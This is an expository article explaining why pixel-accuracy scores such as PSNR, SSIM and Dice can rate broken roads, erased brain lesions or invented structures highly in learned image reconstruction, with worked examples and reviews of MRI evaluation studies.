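# When pixel-accuracy metrics hide structural failures in learned image reconstruction used for safety-critical perception

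## Learned image reconstruction and the scores used to judge it

A computer program draws a road map of a town whose two halves are joined by a single bridge over a river. Every street is in the right place, but a few pixels are missing on the bridge, so the map shows two separate road networks instead of one. A pixel-by-pixel comparison with a correct map would show almost no difference, but a route planner using this map would find no way across the river.

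In learned image reconstruction, a trained neural network produces an image or map from incomplete or degraded measurements. Researchers use it to shorten medical scans, sharpen coarse images and fill holes in depth images. They usually judge the result with a score averaged over all pixels or over many small windows. Such an average is a poor guide to whether a particular road, branch or blood vessel is unbroken, and the downstream task (what the reconstruction is used for, such as planning a route or making a diagnosis) may depend on that continuity.

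### Three kinds of reconstruction

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner does not record an image directly. It records spatial frequencies, the strengths of the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to the image. Engineers call this collection of frequencies k-space. Measuring all of it takes minutes, so a faster scan measures only part. Shang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction*, write the shortened measurement of receiver coil $i$ as

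$$\tilde{k}_i = M F(S_i m) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $m$ is the slice of the body, $S_i$ describes how strongly the coil picks up signal from each place, $F$ is the Fourier transform, which turns an image into its frequencies, $M$ is a mask of ones and zeros that keeps some frequencies and drops the rest, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. In one of their settings, the mask keeps the central 8% of k-space and a quarter of the lines elsewhere, which cuts the measurements by a factor of about 3.2. Filling the gaps with zeros and transforming back produces an image overlaid with displaced copies of the anatomy, an artifact called aliasing. The network must output the image without these copies.

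The measurements do not determine what that image should be, because infinitely many images agree with the same incomplete k-space data (Morshuis, Hein and Baumgartner, 2025, *Understanding Benefits and Pitfalls of Current Methods*). The differences between these images, which do not affect the measurements, make up the null space, and the network fills it in based on its training.

Super-resolution, which makes a sharp image from a coarse one, has the same problem. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reduced computed tomography (CT) images by a factor of four and used a network to restore them. In one abdominal scan, the network turned one continuous loop of bowel into two and added a plaque-like structure elsewhere that the patient did not have. Both errors looked like ordinary anatomy, and only a close comparison with the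 original revealed them.

A depth image gives the distance to the scene at every pixel. *Training Self-Supervised Depth Completion Using Sparse Measurements and a Single Image* (2025) explains that lidar and time-of-flight sensors measure distance directly but leave gaps. Filling these gaps is called depth completion. *S2ML* (2025) reports a test on 1,000 outdoor scenes with 15% of each depth image hidden. A network filled in the hidden parts and lowered the root-mean-square error from 0.134 to 0.073. The "true" depth images in this test came from another network because dense outdoor measurements were unavailable.

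In most tests of learned image reconstruction, researchers discard part of the information in a complete image, let the network restore it, and compare the result with the original, called the reference image. In actual use there is no reference image, so any error the score misses during testing will probably go unnoticed later too.

### Scores for images

The simplest score is the mean squared error (MSE). For a reference $x$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ with $n$ pixels each,

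$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2$$

Lower is better. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB), relative to the range $L$ that pixel values can span:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

A higher PSNR is better, and halving the MSE adds about 3 dB. A PSNR of 40 dB corresponds to a typical pixel error of 1% of the range. Neither MSE nor PSNR depends on where the errors lie, so shuffling all the pixels of both images in the same way would leave both scores unchanged.

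Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, introduced the structural similarity index (SSIM) because MSE matches human judgement badly. They altered a photograph of a boat in five ways, each time to an MSE of about 210 on a scale of 0 to 255 (roughly 25 dB). A uniform brightening left a picture that looked nearly perfect, while blurring and heavy compression plainly spoiled it. SSIM compares small windows of the two images. For a window $x$ of the reference and the matching window $y$ of the reconstruction,

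$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance (a measure of contrast), $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance (whether the two windows get brighter and darker in the same places), and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by almost nothing. The window slides across the image, and the final score is the average over all positions. A perfect match gives 1. The brightened boat scored 0.99, the blurred one 0.71 and the compressed one 0.69.

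In SSIM, "structural" refers to the pattern of light and dark inside a window after differences in brightness and contrast are removed, not to whether a line continues from one window into the next. The default window in a popular software library is 7 pixels wide (*Image Thresholding*, 2026), which is small compared with the length of most roads or vessels. In *Similarity and quality metrics for MR image-to-image translation*, Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues (2025) point out that $C_1$ and $C_2$ grow with the assumed range $L$, so setting $L$ too large pushes SSIM towards 1 almost regardless of the images. They also cite a review of studies that generate MR images from other scans, 84% of which used SSIM and 61% of which used PSNR.

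Low PSNR or SSIM can indicate visible artifacts. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Reconstruction Techniques for Accelerated Brain MRI Scans* (2025) reports a mean SSIM of 0.959 and an average PSNR above 41 dB, and human readers had noted artifacts in the few images that scored low. In a study by Shang and colleagues, two radiologists rated 1,050 image volumes from 50 people on a five-point scale. At the lowest acceleration, a new network received the top mark in 95 to 97% of ratings, while an older one, E2EVarNet, never got more than 3. PSNR and SSIM also ranked the new network higher, but Shang and colleagues judged that the radiologists marked the older one down far more steeply than the metrics did. They attribute this to local artifacts that disappear in an average over the whole image. That explanation seems plausible, but the study did not test it separately, and the two penalties are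 hard to compare because decibels and a five-point scale have no common unit.

### From image to mask

A perception system rarely stops at the image. Often the next step is segmentation, in which a second network labels each pixel as belonging to a structure, such as a road or a piece of cartilage, or not. The result is a mask of ones and zeros. The usual score for a mask is Dice, twice the area that the predicted mask $A$ and the true mask $B$ share, divided by the sum of their areas:

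$$\mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical masks).

Such formulas are used as losses or metrics. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce a loss, while people use a metric to judge the finished network. MSE can serve as either, but using it as the only loss is known to produce blurry images, which *H&E to IHC virtual staining methods in breast cancer* mentions for networks that recolour tissue slides. Almost any computable number can be a metric, but a loss has to respond to small changes in the network's output. Dice computed on finished masks does not, so developers train with a version that uses the network's probabilities instead of ones and zeros.

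The two networks in such a chain are therefore usually trained for different objectives. Morshuis and colleagues trained their basic reconstruction network with MSE and scored its images by PSNR and SSIM. They trained the segmentation networks with Dice plus cross-entropy (a penalty for each pixel where the correct label gets a low probability) and scored the masks by Dice. The table gives their results for bones and cartilage in knee scans taken with an eighth of the full measurements.

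| Input to the segmentation network | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image with zeros in the gaps | 35.0 | 0.857 | 0.938 |
| Reconstruction by a network trained with MSE | 37.6 | 0.909 | 0.938 |
| Reconstruction by compressed sensing, a classical method without a network | 37.5 | 0.900 | 0.943 |
| Output of a network whose final training used only the segmentation loss, plus the image with zeros | 26.0 | 0.477 | 0.937 |

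In the last row, the intermediate image scores very poorly on the usual metrics, yet the masks are about as good as the others, partly because the segmentation network also received the image with zeros. Across individual scans at higher accelerations, Morshuis and colleagues found no positive correlation between PSNR and Dice. Tolpadi, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2023), in *K2S Challenge*, had also found no correlation in a competition on the same kind of knee data.

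I don't think this shows that reconstruction quality is unimportant, because knee bones are large and compact, and could be found even in the image with zeros in the gaps. Dice also counts pixels, so these experiments don't show whether a thin structure would stay connected.

### Components, loops and neighbours

Topology can describe connections in numbers. It studies the properties of a shape that stretching doesn't change. For a mask, these are mainly which parts are connected and which loops exist. The grid below shows a small ring road with a street leading off it. Dots are background, and all other characters are road. Four of the road pixels are marked with letters for reference.

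```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  a  #  #  .  .  .  .  .
.  b  .  #  #  c  #  d  .
.  #  #  #  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

A connected component is a set of road pixels joined to one another by paths that stay on the road. A loop is a closed path of road pixels around some background. This mask has one component and one loop, which surrounds the single dot in the ring. Mathematicians call these counts Betti numbers. Betti 0 is the number of components, Betti 1 is the number of loops and, in three-dimensional images, Betti 2 is the number of enclosed cavities.

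Removing only pixel c splits the street in two, so Betti 0 rises from 1 to 2. Removing only b opens the ring, so Betti 1 drops to 0, but the street stays connected. Removing only d shortens the street and changes neither number. Dice is 22/23, or about 0.96, in all three cases.

Pixel a is a harder case because, once it is gone, the road pixels to its right and below it touch only at a corner. Whether the ring is still closed then depends on whether diagonal neighbours count as connected. *Jordan-Segmentable Masks* (De Benedictis, Altavilla and Del Buono, 2026) distinguishes a pixel's 4-neighbours (left, right, above, below) from its 8-neighbours, which also include the diagonals. Without a, the ring is closed only if 8-neighbours count as connected.

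The background needs a different connectivity rule from the structure. If diagonals count as connections for both, the ring without pixel a is closed, yet the dot inside it still connects to the outside diagonally, through the corner where the road passes. If diagonals count for neither, the ring is open, yet the dot is still shut in. De Benedictis and colleagues call this the connectivity paradox. The remedy, which goes back to a proof by Rosenfeld, is to use 8-neighbours, which include diagonals, for one and 4-neighbours for the other. Either assignment works, but the choice can affect published comparisons of methods. *Continuous-tone Simple Points* (2026) uses 8-neighbours for the structure, whereas De Benedictis and colleagues use them for the background.

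The Betti error is the difference between the Betti numbers of a predicted mask and those of the true one. *Disconnect to Connect* (2025) notes that one can compute it over the whole image or in many small patches. Over the whole image, mistakes can cancel, so a Betti error of zero doesn't guarantee that the right things are connected. For example, a map that cuts one road in two and omits another, isolated road still has the right number of components.

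### Four structural errors

Four kinds of mistake recur in the cases that follow.

| Error | What happens | Effect on the Betti numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Break | A continuous structure has a gap | One more component, or one loop fewer if the gap lies on a loop |
| Missing part | A structure or the end of a branch is absent | One component fewer if the part stood alone, often none if it was a dead end |
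| False connection | Two separate places are joined | One component fewer, or one more loop if they already belonged together |
| Invented part | The prediction contains a structure that does not exist | One more component if it stands alone, often none if it is a spur |

Much of the evidence on such errors comes from segmentation. *Towards High-Quality Image Segmentation* (2026) attributes broken thin structures and small invented regions to treating pixels independently. *Efficient Betti Matching Enables Topology-Aware 3D Segmentation via Persistent Homology* (2024) describes a thin bridge, only a few voxels (three-dimensional pixels) in size, that falsely joins two objects. *Topology-Preserving Deep Image Segmentation* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2019) shows microscope images of brain tissue in which small gaps in the cell membranes merge many neurons into one. The same mistake is a break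 if one is tracing the membranes and a false connection if one is tracing the cells.

A reconstructed greyscale image has no components or loops until someone decides which pixels count as structure, by a brightness threshold or by segmentation. A break in the final mask may therefore come from the reconstruction or from this later step. Most writers use "hallucination" for plausible structure that the true scene does not contain, but Kc and colleagues also include the removal of real structure.

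Missing a spot the size of an early cancer is a local error, but not always a topological one. It lowers Betti 0 by one if the mask labels tumours and this one stands alone. But if the mask labels the whole organ and the tumour is only a slight change of brightness inside it, missing the tumour leaves every component and loop unchanged. Counting pixels may not reveal the error either. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a prediction that finds nearly all the diseased voxels in a scan but misses whole lesions because they are small. Checking each lesion separately reveals these misses without using topology.

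## Why a pixel score can rate a broken line highly

### One road, several errors

Take a map tile of 256 by 256 pixels. A straight road 4 pixels wide crosses it from left to right. Road pixels have the value 1 and all others the value 0, so 1,024 of the tile's 65,536 pixels are road. A network reconstructs the tile perfectly except for a gap 4 pixels long. That makes 16 wrong pixels, each with a squared error of 1:

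$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{16}{65536}\approx 0.000244,\qquad \mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{0.000244}\approx 36.1\ \mathrm{dB}$$

The predicted mask contains 1,008 of the 1,024 true road pixels and no false ones, which gives a Dice of 2 × 1,008 / (1,008 + 1,024), or 0.992. But the 16 missing pixels split the road into two connected components, so the mask shows no continuous route across the tile.

The table compares this gap with other errors. The false bridge row describes a hypothetical tile with two parallel roads 6 pixels apart, where the network wrongly joins the roads with a strip 4 pixels wide.

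| Error | Wrong pixels | PSNR (dB) | Dice | Connected components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap across the road | 16 | 36.1 | 0.992 | 2 instead of 1 |
| Pixels missing along one edge of the road | 16 | 36.1 | 0.992 | Correct |
| False bridge between two roads | 24 | 34.4 | 0.994 | 1 instead of 2 |
| Every pixel off by 0.02 | All, slightly | 34.0 | 1 after thresholding | Correct |
| Road 5 pixels wide instead of 4 | 256 | 24.1 | 0.889 | Correct |

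In the fourth row, road pixels have the value 0.98 and background pixels 0.02. A threshold of 0.5 turns this image into the correct mask, yet its PSNR is lower than that of the broken road or the false bridge. The widened road has by far the worst scores, although a route planner would find the same routes on it. The first two rows have identical scores, and only a measure of connectivity, such as a comparison of shortest routes, would distinguish them.

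SSIM also rates the broken line highly. Its original form averages scores over windows of 11 by 11 pixels, which fit into the tile in 246² = 60,516 positions. Only 14² = 196 of these windows, about 0.3%, touch the gap. Even if they all scored 0, the average would be 0.997. With all pixels in a window weighted equally, the worst windows score about 0.65, and the average is about 0.999.

The intact road with every pixel off by 0.02 gets an SSIM of only about 0.25. With the usual constant $C_1 = 0.0001$, a window of black background that should be 0 but is 0.02 scores 0.2, and such windows fill most of the tile. This penalty is specific to flat black areas and would be much smaller in a photograph, but the score for this tile depends almost entirely on the empty land around the road.

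PSNR also depends on the size of the tile. In a tile of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the same gap gives a PSNR of 48.2 dB, because the same 16 errors are averaged over 16 times as many pixels. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) gives this averaging as one reason why the root-mean-square error often misses local details in reconstructed images, and measures the error inside a chosen region instead. In a patch of 16 by 16 pixels around the gap, the PSNR is only 12.0 dB, but this method requires knowing where to put the patch.

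This arithmetic proves that a broken line can score highly, but not how often real networks break lines. Chen and Wang (2026) give some evidence for segmentation in *Seen but Not Connected*, using CT scans of arteries. They trained a standard network, nnU-Net, which reached a Dice of 89% for heart arteries and 88% for lung arteries. But in the last 20 mm of each branch, the parts of the mask still connected to the root of the tree covered only 77% and 80% of the length. Chen and Wang also altered the correct masks of the heart arteries. Cutting 10 mm off the end of every branch removed 43% of the centerline in these outer parts but lowered Dice by only 4 points. Drawing every vessel one voxel thicker lowered it by 41 points.

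### The average of the possible images

Training a network on squared error can itself cause breaks. Suppose the road may have a side branch, and the measurements do not settle whether it does. Of all the scenes that would give these measurements, 30% contain the branch. The network receives the same input in every case, so it must give the same output $v$ at a pixel of the branch. Its expected squared error there is

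$$E(v)=0.3\,(1-v)^2+0.7\,v^2$$

The derivative is $2v-0.6$, so the error is smallest at $v=0.3$, where it is 0.21, compared with 0.30 for leaving the branch out ($v=0$) and 0.70 for drawing it in full ($v=1$). The output with the lowest error is a faint grey branch, which exists in none of the possible scenes. A threshold of 0.5 then deletes it. If a map has ten such branches, about three of them are real, but the mask contains none.

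The same holds for whole images. Blau and Michaeli (2017) explain in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that averaging all images that could have produced the measurements, weighted by probability, gives the lowest mean squared error. They demonstrated this on noisy pictures of 100 small images each, mostly handwritten digits with a few blanks. The average was a blur. Choosing the single most probable image avoided the blur, but as the noise increased, more digits came out blank. This method would also remove the side branch, since the most probable scene has no branch. Cross-entropy loss does not help either, because its minimum is also at 0.3. Mean absolute error has its minimum at 0, which removes the branch even before thresholding.

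A road can disappear even when it is certain to exist. Suppose the 4-pixel-wide road is equally likely to be in any of nine positions, from 4 pixels above its expected position to 4 pixels below. Each pixel is part of the road in at most four of the nine cases, so its average is at most 4/9, or about 0.44, and thresholding removes the entire road.

Misplaced training labels create a similar problem in road segmentation. In *Promoting Connectivity of Network-Like Structures by Enforcing Region Separation*, Oner, Koziński and colleagues (2020) found hand-drawn road lines up to 5 pixels away from the roads in the images. They report that networks trained on such labels with a pixel-wise loss, either cross-entropy or MSE, produce interrupted roads, missed junctions and false connections.

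Averaging can also hide a break. Suppose a road has ten doubtful spots, each intact with probability 0.9. Every spot passes the threshold, so the map shows an unbroken road, but if the spots are independent, the chance that the whole road is intact is only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. The probabilities at individual pixels do not alone determine the probability that the road is connected.

These derivations describe a network that has reached the minimum of its loss. In practice, a low output can have other causes. Chen and Wang's segmentation networks missed some arteries at the 0.5 threshold. For 59% of the missed outer centerline in the heart and 58% in the lungs, the networks still gave a probability of at least 0.01 nearby, versus only 7% and 14% of comparable background points. Chen and Wang suspect that the training labels are partly the cause, because human annotators often stop before a vessel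 ends. Results from networks retrained on extended labels supported this.

Lowering the threshold mainly made the existing vessels thicker. In the heart scans, at most 16% of the added volume extended the vessel tree. Chen and Wang instead followed lines of locally highest probability outward from the mask. Without retraining the network, this raised the share of outer-branch length covered from 77% to 91% in the heart and from 80% to 96% in the lungs. So the threshold, rather than the network, removed at least some of the missing branches.

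Another remedy is to give errors on the structure more weight. If an error on a real branch pixel counts $w$ times as much as an error on the background, the best output for a branch with probability $p$ becomes

$$v=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}$$

With $p=0.3$ and $w=3$, this is 0.56, and the branch survives the threshold. But it also appears in the 70% of scenes that have no branch. *VAMOS-OCTA* (2026) uses a weighted squared error to reconstruct damaged scans of blood vessels in the eye. The weight increases with the true brightness, which emphasises real vessels, and with the predicted brightness, which is meant to discourage invented ones. Weighting can shift the balance between erased and invented structure, but it adds no information about whether this branch exists.

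### What the measurements leave open

That information may be missing altogether. The Fourier transform of an image with only two pixels, $p$ and $q$, consists of their sum and their difference. Suppose a shortened scan records only the sum, which is 1. If $p$ covers a piece of a road and $q$ lies in an open field far away, then $(p,q)=(1,0)$ is an intact road, while $(0,1)$ is a broken road and a bright object in the field. Both images fit the measurement exactly. Adding some amount to $p$ and subtracting the same amount from $q$ never changes the sum, and these changes form the null space.

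Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, split every image into a part that the measurements determine and a part in the null space. For the intact road, this gives

$$(1,0)=(0.5,\,0.5)+(0.5,\,-0.5)$$

The broken road has the same first part, but its second part is $(-0.5,\,0.5)$. The scan measures only the first part, so the network has to fill in the second from its training.

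Many reconstruction methods include a step that forces the output to agree with the measurements. Suppose a network outputs $(0.9,\,0.3)$. The sum is 1.2 instead of 1, so the correction subtracts 0.1 from each pixel and gives $(0.8,\,0.2)$. The difference between the pixels is still 0.6. If the road is broken, the corrected image matches the scan exactly but still shows a nearly intact road. Checking an image against the measurements can therefore reveal errors, but it cannot confirm a structure that depends on the null space.

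Some gaps lie outside the null space. If a coarse image stores the average of each 4-by-4 block of pixels, and the 4-pixel gap in the road fills one block, then the gap changes that coarse pixel from 1 to 0. If a network closed the gap, a simple check would show that its output does not match the coarse image. However, moving a single road pixel within its block would leave the coarse image unchanged.

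Noise enlarges the part of the image that the measurements can't recover. Suppose the scanner also recorded one hundredth of the difference $p-q$, with noise of about 0.05. Recovering the difference means multiplying by 100, which also multiplies the noise and gives an error of about 5. The true difference lies between −1 and 1, so the error would swamp it. Bhadra and colleagues therefore include such barely measured parts in a generalized null space.

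*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) shows that a network can become sensitive to small noise when its training does not account for the null space, also called the kernel. Suppose the training data contain the intact road $(1,0)$ and a slightly brighter version of the broken one, $(0,\,1.01)$. The measured sums are 1 and 1.01. A network that reconstructs both images correctly must switch from an intact road to a broken one when its input changes by 0.01, so a little noise is enough to produce the wrong image. The paper proves that such failures occur with nonzero probability under reasonable models of random noise, whatever the network's design.

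The same paper also reports tests of existing reconstruction networks. One MRI network produced a false dark area with the worst of 100 random noise patterns, and again with a single randomly drawn pattern. Another network, which had learned to reconstruct ellipses, was given an image that also contained a bird and a logo. It washed them out and distorted a neighbouring ellipse. The theorem does not give the frequency of such errors in clinical use, which depends on the scanner, the noise and the patients.

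### Details that no method can determine

The two-pixel problem is a case of a general limit described by Iagaru and colleagues in 2026. For a given measurement, let $D$ be the greatest distance between any two realistic images that could have produced it, allowing for noise. Any method's output is at least $D/2$ away from one of the two most distant images, because no point can be closer than that to both. For the intact and the broken road, $D=\sqrt{2}$, so the error is at least 0.71 in one of the two cases. The grey compromise $(0.5,\,0.5)$ achieves this minimum, but it is not a realistic image of either scene.

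Suppose a method always outputs a realistic image that agrees with the measurements. Iagaru and colleagues prove that if it gives one answer per measurement, or several very similar ones, it hallucinates some detail of any size up to $D/2$ for at least one possible scene. Their definition of hallucination includes missing details as well as added ones. Accuracy on one scene causes the error on another, because a method that always reconstructs the intact road perfectly from a sum of 1 must also show an intact road when a broken road gives the same sum. The theorem applies to any reconstruction method, with or without a neural network, and only better measurements or a narrower range of possible scenes can reduce $D$.

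If a method agrees with its measurements, any details it hallucinates can change those measurements by at most twice the noise limit.

Iagaru and colleagues looked for such details in Sentinel-2 satellite images, which a network sharpens from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5. They took a detail from one image, kept only the part in the null space, and pasted it into another. In one example, this changed the apparent condition of some buildings. The altered image looked realistic and had practically the same coarse version, so no method can determine the buildings' condition from the coarse image alone. In another example, they tried to remove a group of houses, but the null-space part only blurred them. The coarse image contained enough evidence of the houses that any reconstruction consistent with it would have to show something similar.

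Iagaru and colleagues then cut 179 image pairs into patches 40 metres wide and searched for different patches with nearly the same coarse version. In one forest scene, the coarse data were also consistent with farmland among the trees, which is unlikely but possible. Across these patches, the network's worst-case errors were often close to the lower limit $D/2$. The researchers think the network was producing values near the middle of the possible images, at the expense of sharpness, much like the grey branch.

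Using brain MRI with an eighth of the full measurements, researchers used the same method to add blood vessels to one image and remove them from another. The reconstructions showed no trace of either change. But a tumour-like mass left a clear signal in the measurements, and its null-space part, which the measurements cannot detect, looked very different from the original mass. A reconstruction method consistent with the measurements therefore could not have invented the mass in its original form.

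The theorems are exact, but to apply them, someone must decide which images are realistic. In the pasting experiments, people judged this by eye. A finite collection of images can only underestimate $D$, and among more than 16,500 brain slices, Iagaru and colleagues found no two whose measurements were similar enough to use. The theorems also don't establish how often the true scene is one that the method gets wrong, and a broken road that fits the measurements may be very rare.

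### Realism and error

Blurred images look wrong, so many developers add a loss that rewards realism. The table below shows the drawback of this loss, using the example of the uncertain branch. An ideal judge sees equal numbers of real and reconstructed images, looks only at the place where the branch may be, and guesses which images are real. The last two columns give shares of all scenes.

| Output | Expected squared error | Judge is right | Branch erased | Branch invented |
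|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always grey, 0.3 | 0.21 | 100% | Depends on threshold | Depends on threshold |
| Never a branch | 0.30 | 65% | 30% | 0% |
| A branch at random, 30% of the time | 0.42 | 50% | 21% | 21% |

The random output is perfectly realistic, since branches appear exactly as often as in real scenes and the judge can only guess. But it has twice the error of the grey output and shows a branch that isn't there in about a fifth of all scenes. Only 30% of the branches it shows are real.

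Blau and Michaeli proved that this trade-off is general. They define distortion as the average difference between a reconstruction and its reference image, and they measure realism by how closely the distribution of reconstructed images matches that of real ones. When the measurements do not determine the image, the permitted distortion limits how realistic a method can be, and permitting less distortion never raises that limit. This holds for any measure of distortion, including SSIM. For squared error, a method can achieve perfect realism with at most twice the smallest possible MSE, a loss of about 3 dB in PSNR, by choosing at random among the possible images according to their probabilities given the measurements.

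Developers often approach this limit with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A second network learns to distinguish reconstructions from real images, and the reconstruction network's loss includes a penalty for being detected. When Blau and Michaeli increased this penalty in a test on denoising images of digits, the results gradually changed from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. They also compared 16 super-resolution methods. None combined the lowest distortion with the highest realism, and the most realistic ones had root-mean-square errors nearly 1.4 times the lowest, close to the predicted 3 dB.

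The proof concerns the best possible methods, so a method well short of the limit can still improve in both respects. The proof also does not establish what form the additional error takes. It could be a false road, or it could be misplaced blades of grass, which would not matter.

In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) linked realism more directly to hallucination. They proved that perfect realism at least doubles the uncertainty inherent in the problem, measured as the statistical spread of the errors. Their tests on super-resolution and on filling in missing parts of images showed the expected pattern, but used an upper bound on the spread because the spread is hard to estimate for large images. They treat this spread as a measure of hallucination, but it does not count invented objects or broken connections.

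Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, compared networks that remove blur from telescope images or sharpen photographs, and found that networks with similar pixel accuracy differed in how much they hallucinated. They counted an error in a local feature as hallucination when it exceeded a margin calibrated on other images.

Image compression raises the same problem, because a network has to restore a picture from a limited number of bits. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how Blau and Michaeli extended their trade-off to include the number of bits. Tatwawadi, Rahimzadeh and colleagues at Apple found in *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression* (2026) that a GAN loss made decompressed photographs look much more realistic, but invented details unless combined with losses that compare the output with the original. Text needed further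 protection, since even a tiny invented stroke can make a word unreadable. They used a text detector to find it, penalised pixel errors heavily there, and reduced the influence of the GAN loss. This works because the detector can locate the text in the original image during training. Protecting a thin road or blood vessel in the same way would require a reliable map of where it runs.

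## Brain MRI: erased lesions and unchanged scores

An MRI scanner records k-space line by line, and its hardware limits how quickly one line can follow another. To save time, a scan at fourfold acceleration records only about a quarter of the lines, and a network estimates the rest. Manufacturers already sell products that work this way. In a brain scan, the missing detail may be a fresh stroke a few millimetres wide. The studies below describe reconstruction errors, mostly missing lesions and invented vessels or folds.

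### The cost of an erased lesion in decibels

Suppose a network reconstructs a brain with the same mean squared error, $b$, everywhere. A second reconstruction is identical except that it erases a lesion. The lesion fills a share $f$ of the volume, and the error inside it is now $r$ times $b$. The error over the whole volume becomes

$$\mathrm{MSE}=f\,r\,b+(1-f)\,b=b\,\bigl(1+f(r-1)\bigr)$$

PSNR depends on the logarithm of the MSE, so $b$ and the brightness range cancel out when one PSNR is subtracted from the other. Erasing the lesion lowers the PSNR by

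$$10\log_{10}\bigl(1+f(r-1)\bigr)\ \mathrm{dB}$$

*Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to a lacunar infarct, a small stroke deep in the brain, of 100 cubic millimetres. A sphere of that volume is 5.8 mm across, just large enough to show up on an ordinary stroke scan. In a brain of 1.4 litres, $f$ is 100/1,400,000, or about 0.00007. With $r=100$, the PSNR drops by $10\log_{10}(1.0071)$, or about 0.03 dB. Researchers usually report PSNR to two decimal places, so erasing the whole infarct would change the last digit by about 3.

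This bound is computed from assumed values, is not an observed frequency, and depends heavily on $r$. At a PSNR of 40 dB, the typical error is 1% of the brightness range, so $r=100$ means the lesion's brightness is wrong by 10% of the range. A fresh infarct can stand out much more than that on diffusion-weighted images, which show where water moves less freely than usual. If erasing it changes the brightness by half the range, $r$ is 2,500. The table gives the loss for both values of $r$ in a 1.4-litre brain.

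| Volume of erased lesion | Diameter | PSNR loss at r = 100 | PSNR loss at r = 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm³ | 2.1 mm | 0.0015 dB | 0.04 dB |
| 100 mm³ | 5.8 mm | 0.03 dB | 0.71 dB |
| 500 mm³ | 9.8 mm | 0.15 dB | 2.8 dB |

Losing a large, bright lesion would therefore lower PSNR by several decibels in an otherwise accurate image. The drop is also larger if PSNR is computed only on a slice that contains the lesion. In a slice of 260 by 311 mm, the 100 mm³ infarct covers about 0.03% of the area, and erasing it at $r=100$ lowers PSNR by 0.14 dB. But a drop of this size is hard to recognise, because the PSNR with the lesion intact is unknown and scores vary from patient to patient.

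Squaring also removes the sign of an error. A lesion that is too dark adds as much to the MSE as harmless noise of the same strength over the same volume, although only the darkening can hide a stroke. Some researchers train networks with extra weight on errors inside lesions, which requires a mask marking the lesions. Mai and colleagues found several such studies, but none in which radiologists also assessed the resulting images.

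### How researchers evaluated 263 methods and protocols

Checking whether the scores miss lesions in practice requires radiologists to read the scored images. Mai and colleagues reviewed how often researchers had done this for brain MRI. In July 2026 they searched seven databases and found 27,327 records. They read 1,068 reports in full and kept 263 studies of accelerated or network-based reconstruction and its evaluation, published between 1995 and 2026. For each study, they recorded how the researchers had tested the images.

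According to these records, 84 studies used a pixel-based metric, 57 used human readers, and only 18 used both on the same data. None reported a rank correlation between a pixel metric and radiologists' diagnostic assessments, which would measure whether radiologists also judge higher-scoring images to be better. So these studies do not establish how well PSNR or SSIM can substitute for a radiologist's assessment.

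The figure of 18 is probably too low. The reviewers labeled metrics from titles, abstracts and index terms, and abstracts often leave out routine scores. By their labels, 39 of the 57 reader studies used no pixel metric, which Mai and colleagues consider implausible. If all 57 used one, the share with both would be 22% instead of 7%. Mai and colleagues write that correcting the labels could only widen the gap they measured, but this seems to be a mistake, because each missed pixel metric found in the full text of a reader study would narrow it.

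The review team also did not test whether two reviewers would have assigned the same labels, and 4 of the 61 studies first labelled as reader studies turned out to have no human readers. The team failed to obtain 81 reports. Some of these probably contain reader studies, which are more common in subscription journals. Among studies from 2023 onwards, 52% of those available only by subscription had human readers, compared with 15% of the rest.

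Of 80 studies that used generative networks, 31 mentioned hallucinations or unstable results in their abstracts or index terms, but only 9 had human readers. The researchers most aware of invented anatomy were thus among the least likely to ask a radiologist to look for it, which is hard to explain by missing labels alone.

### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition that provides one of the few direct comparisons between SSIM and radiologists' judgments. Eight groups reconstructed brain scans from a quarter or an eighth of the full measurements. In a third track, called Transfer, the groups had a quarter of the measurements from GE and Philips machines, but all the training scans came from Siemens machines. The organisers withheld the complete data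 of 894 scans to score the entries.

The three teams with the highest SSIM in each track became finalists. Six radiologists then ranked the finalists' images in six cases per track, without knowing which team had made each one. They judged how well each image showed the abnormality, such as a tumour or a stroke, and had the fully measured image for comparison.

In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also received the best average rank. This gives the metric only limited support, because a single team, AIRS Medical, won all three tracks by both standards, so the 18 cases mostly repeat one result. The radiologists also could not prefer an entry that SSIM had eliminated, because they never saw one. In the fourfold and eightfold tracks, the SSIM of the second and third entries differed by only 0.001 and 0.002, and the radiologists reversed their order.

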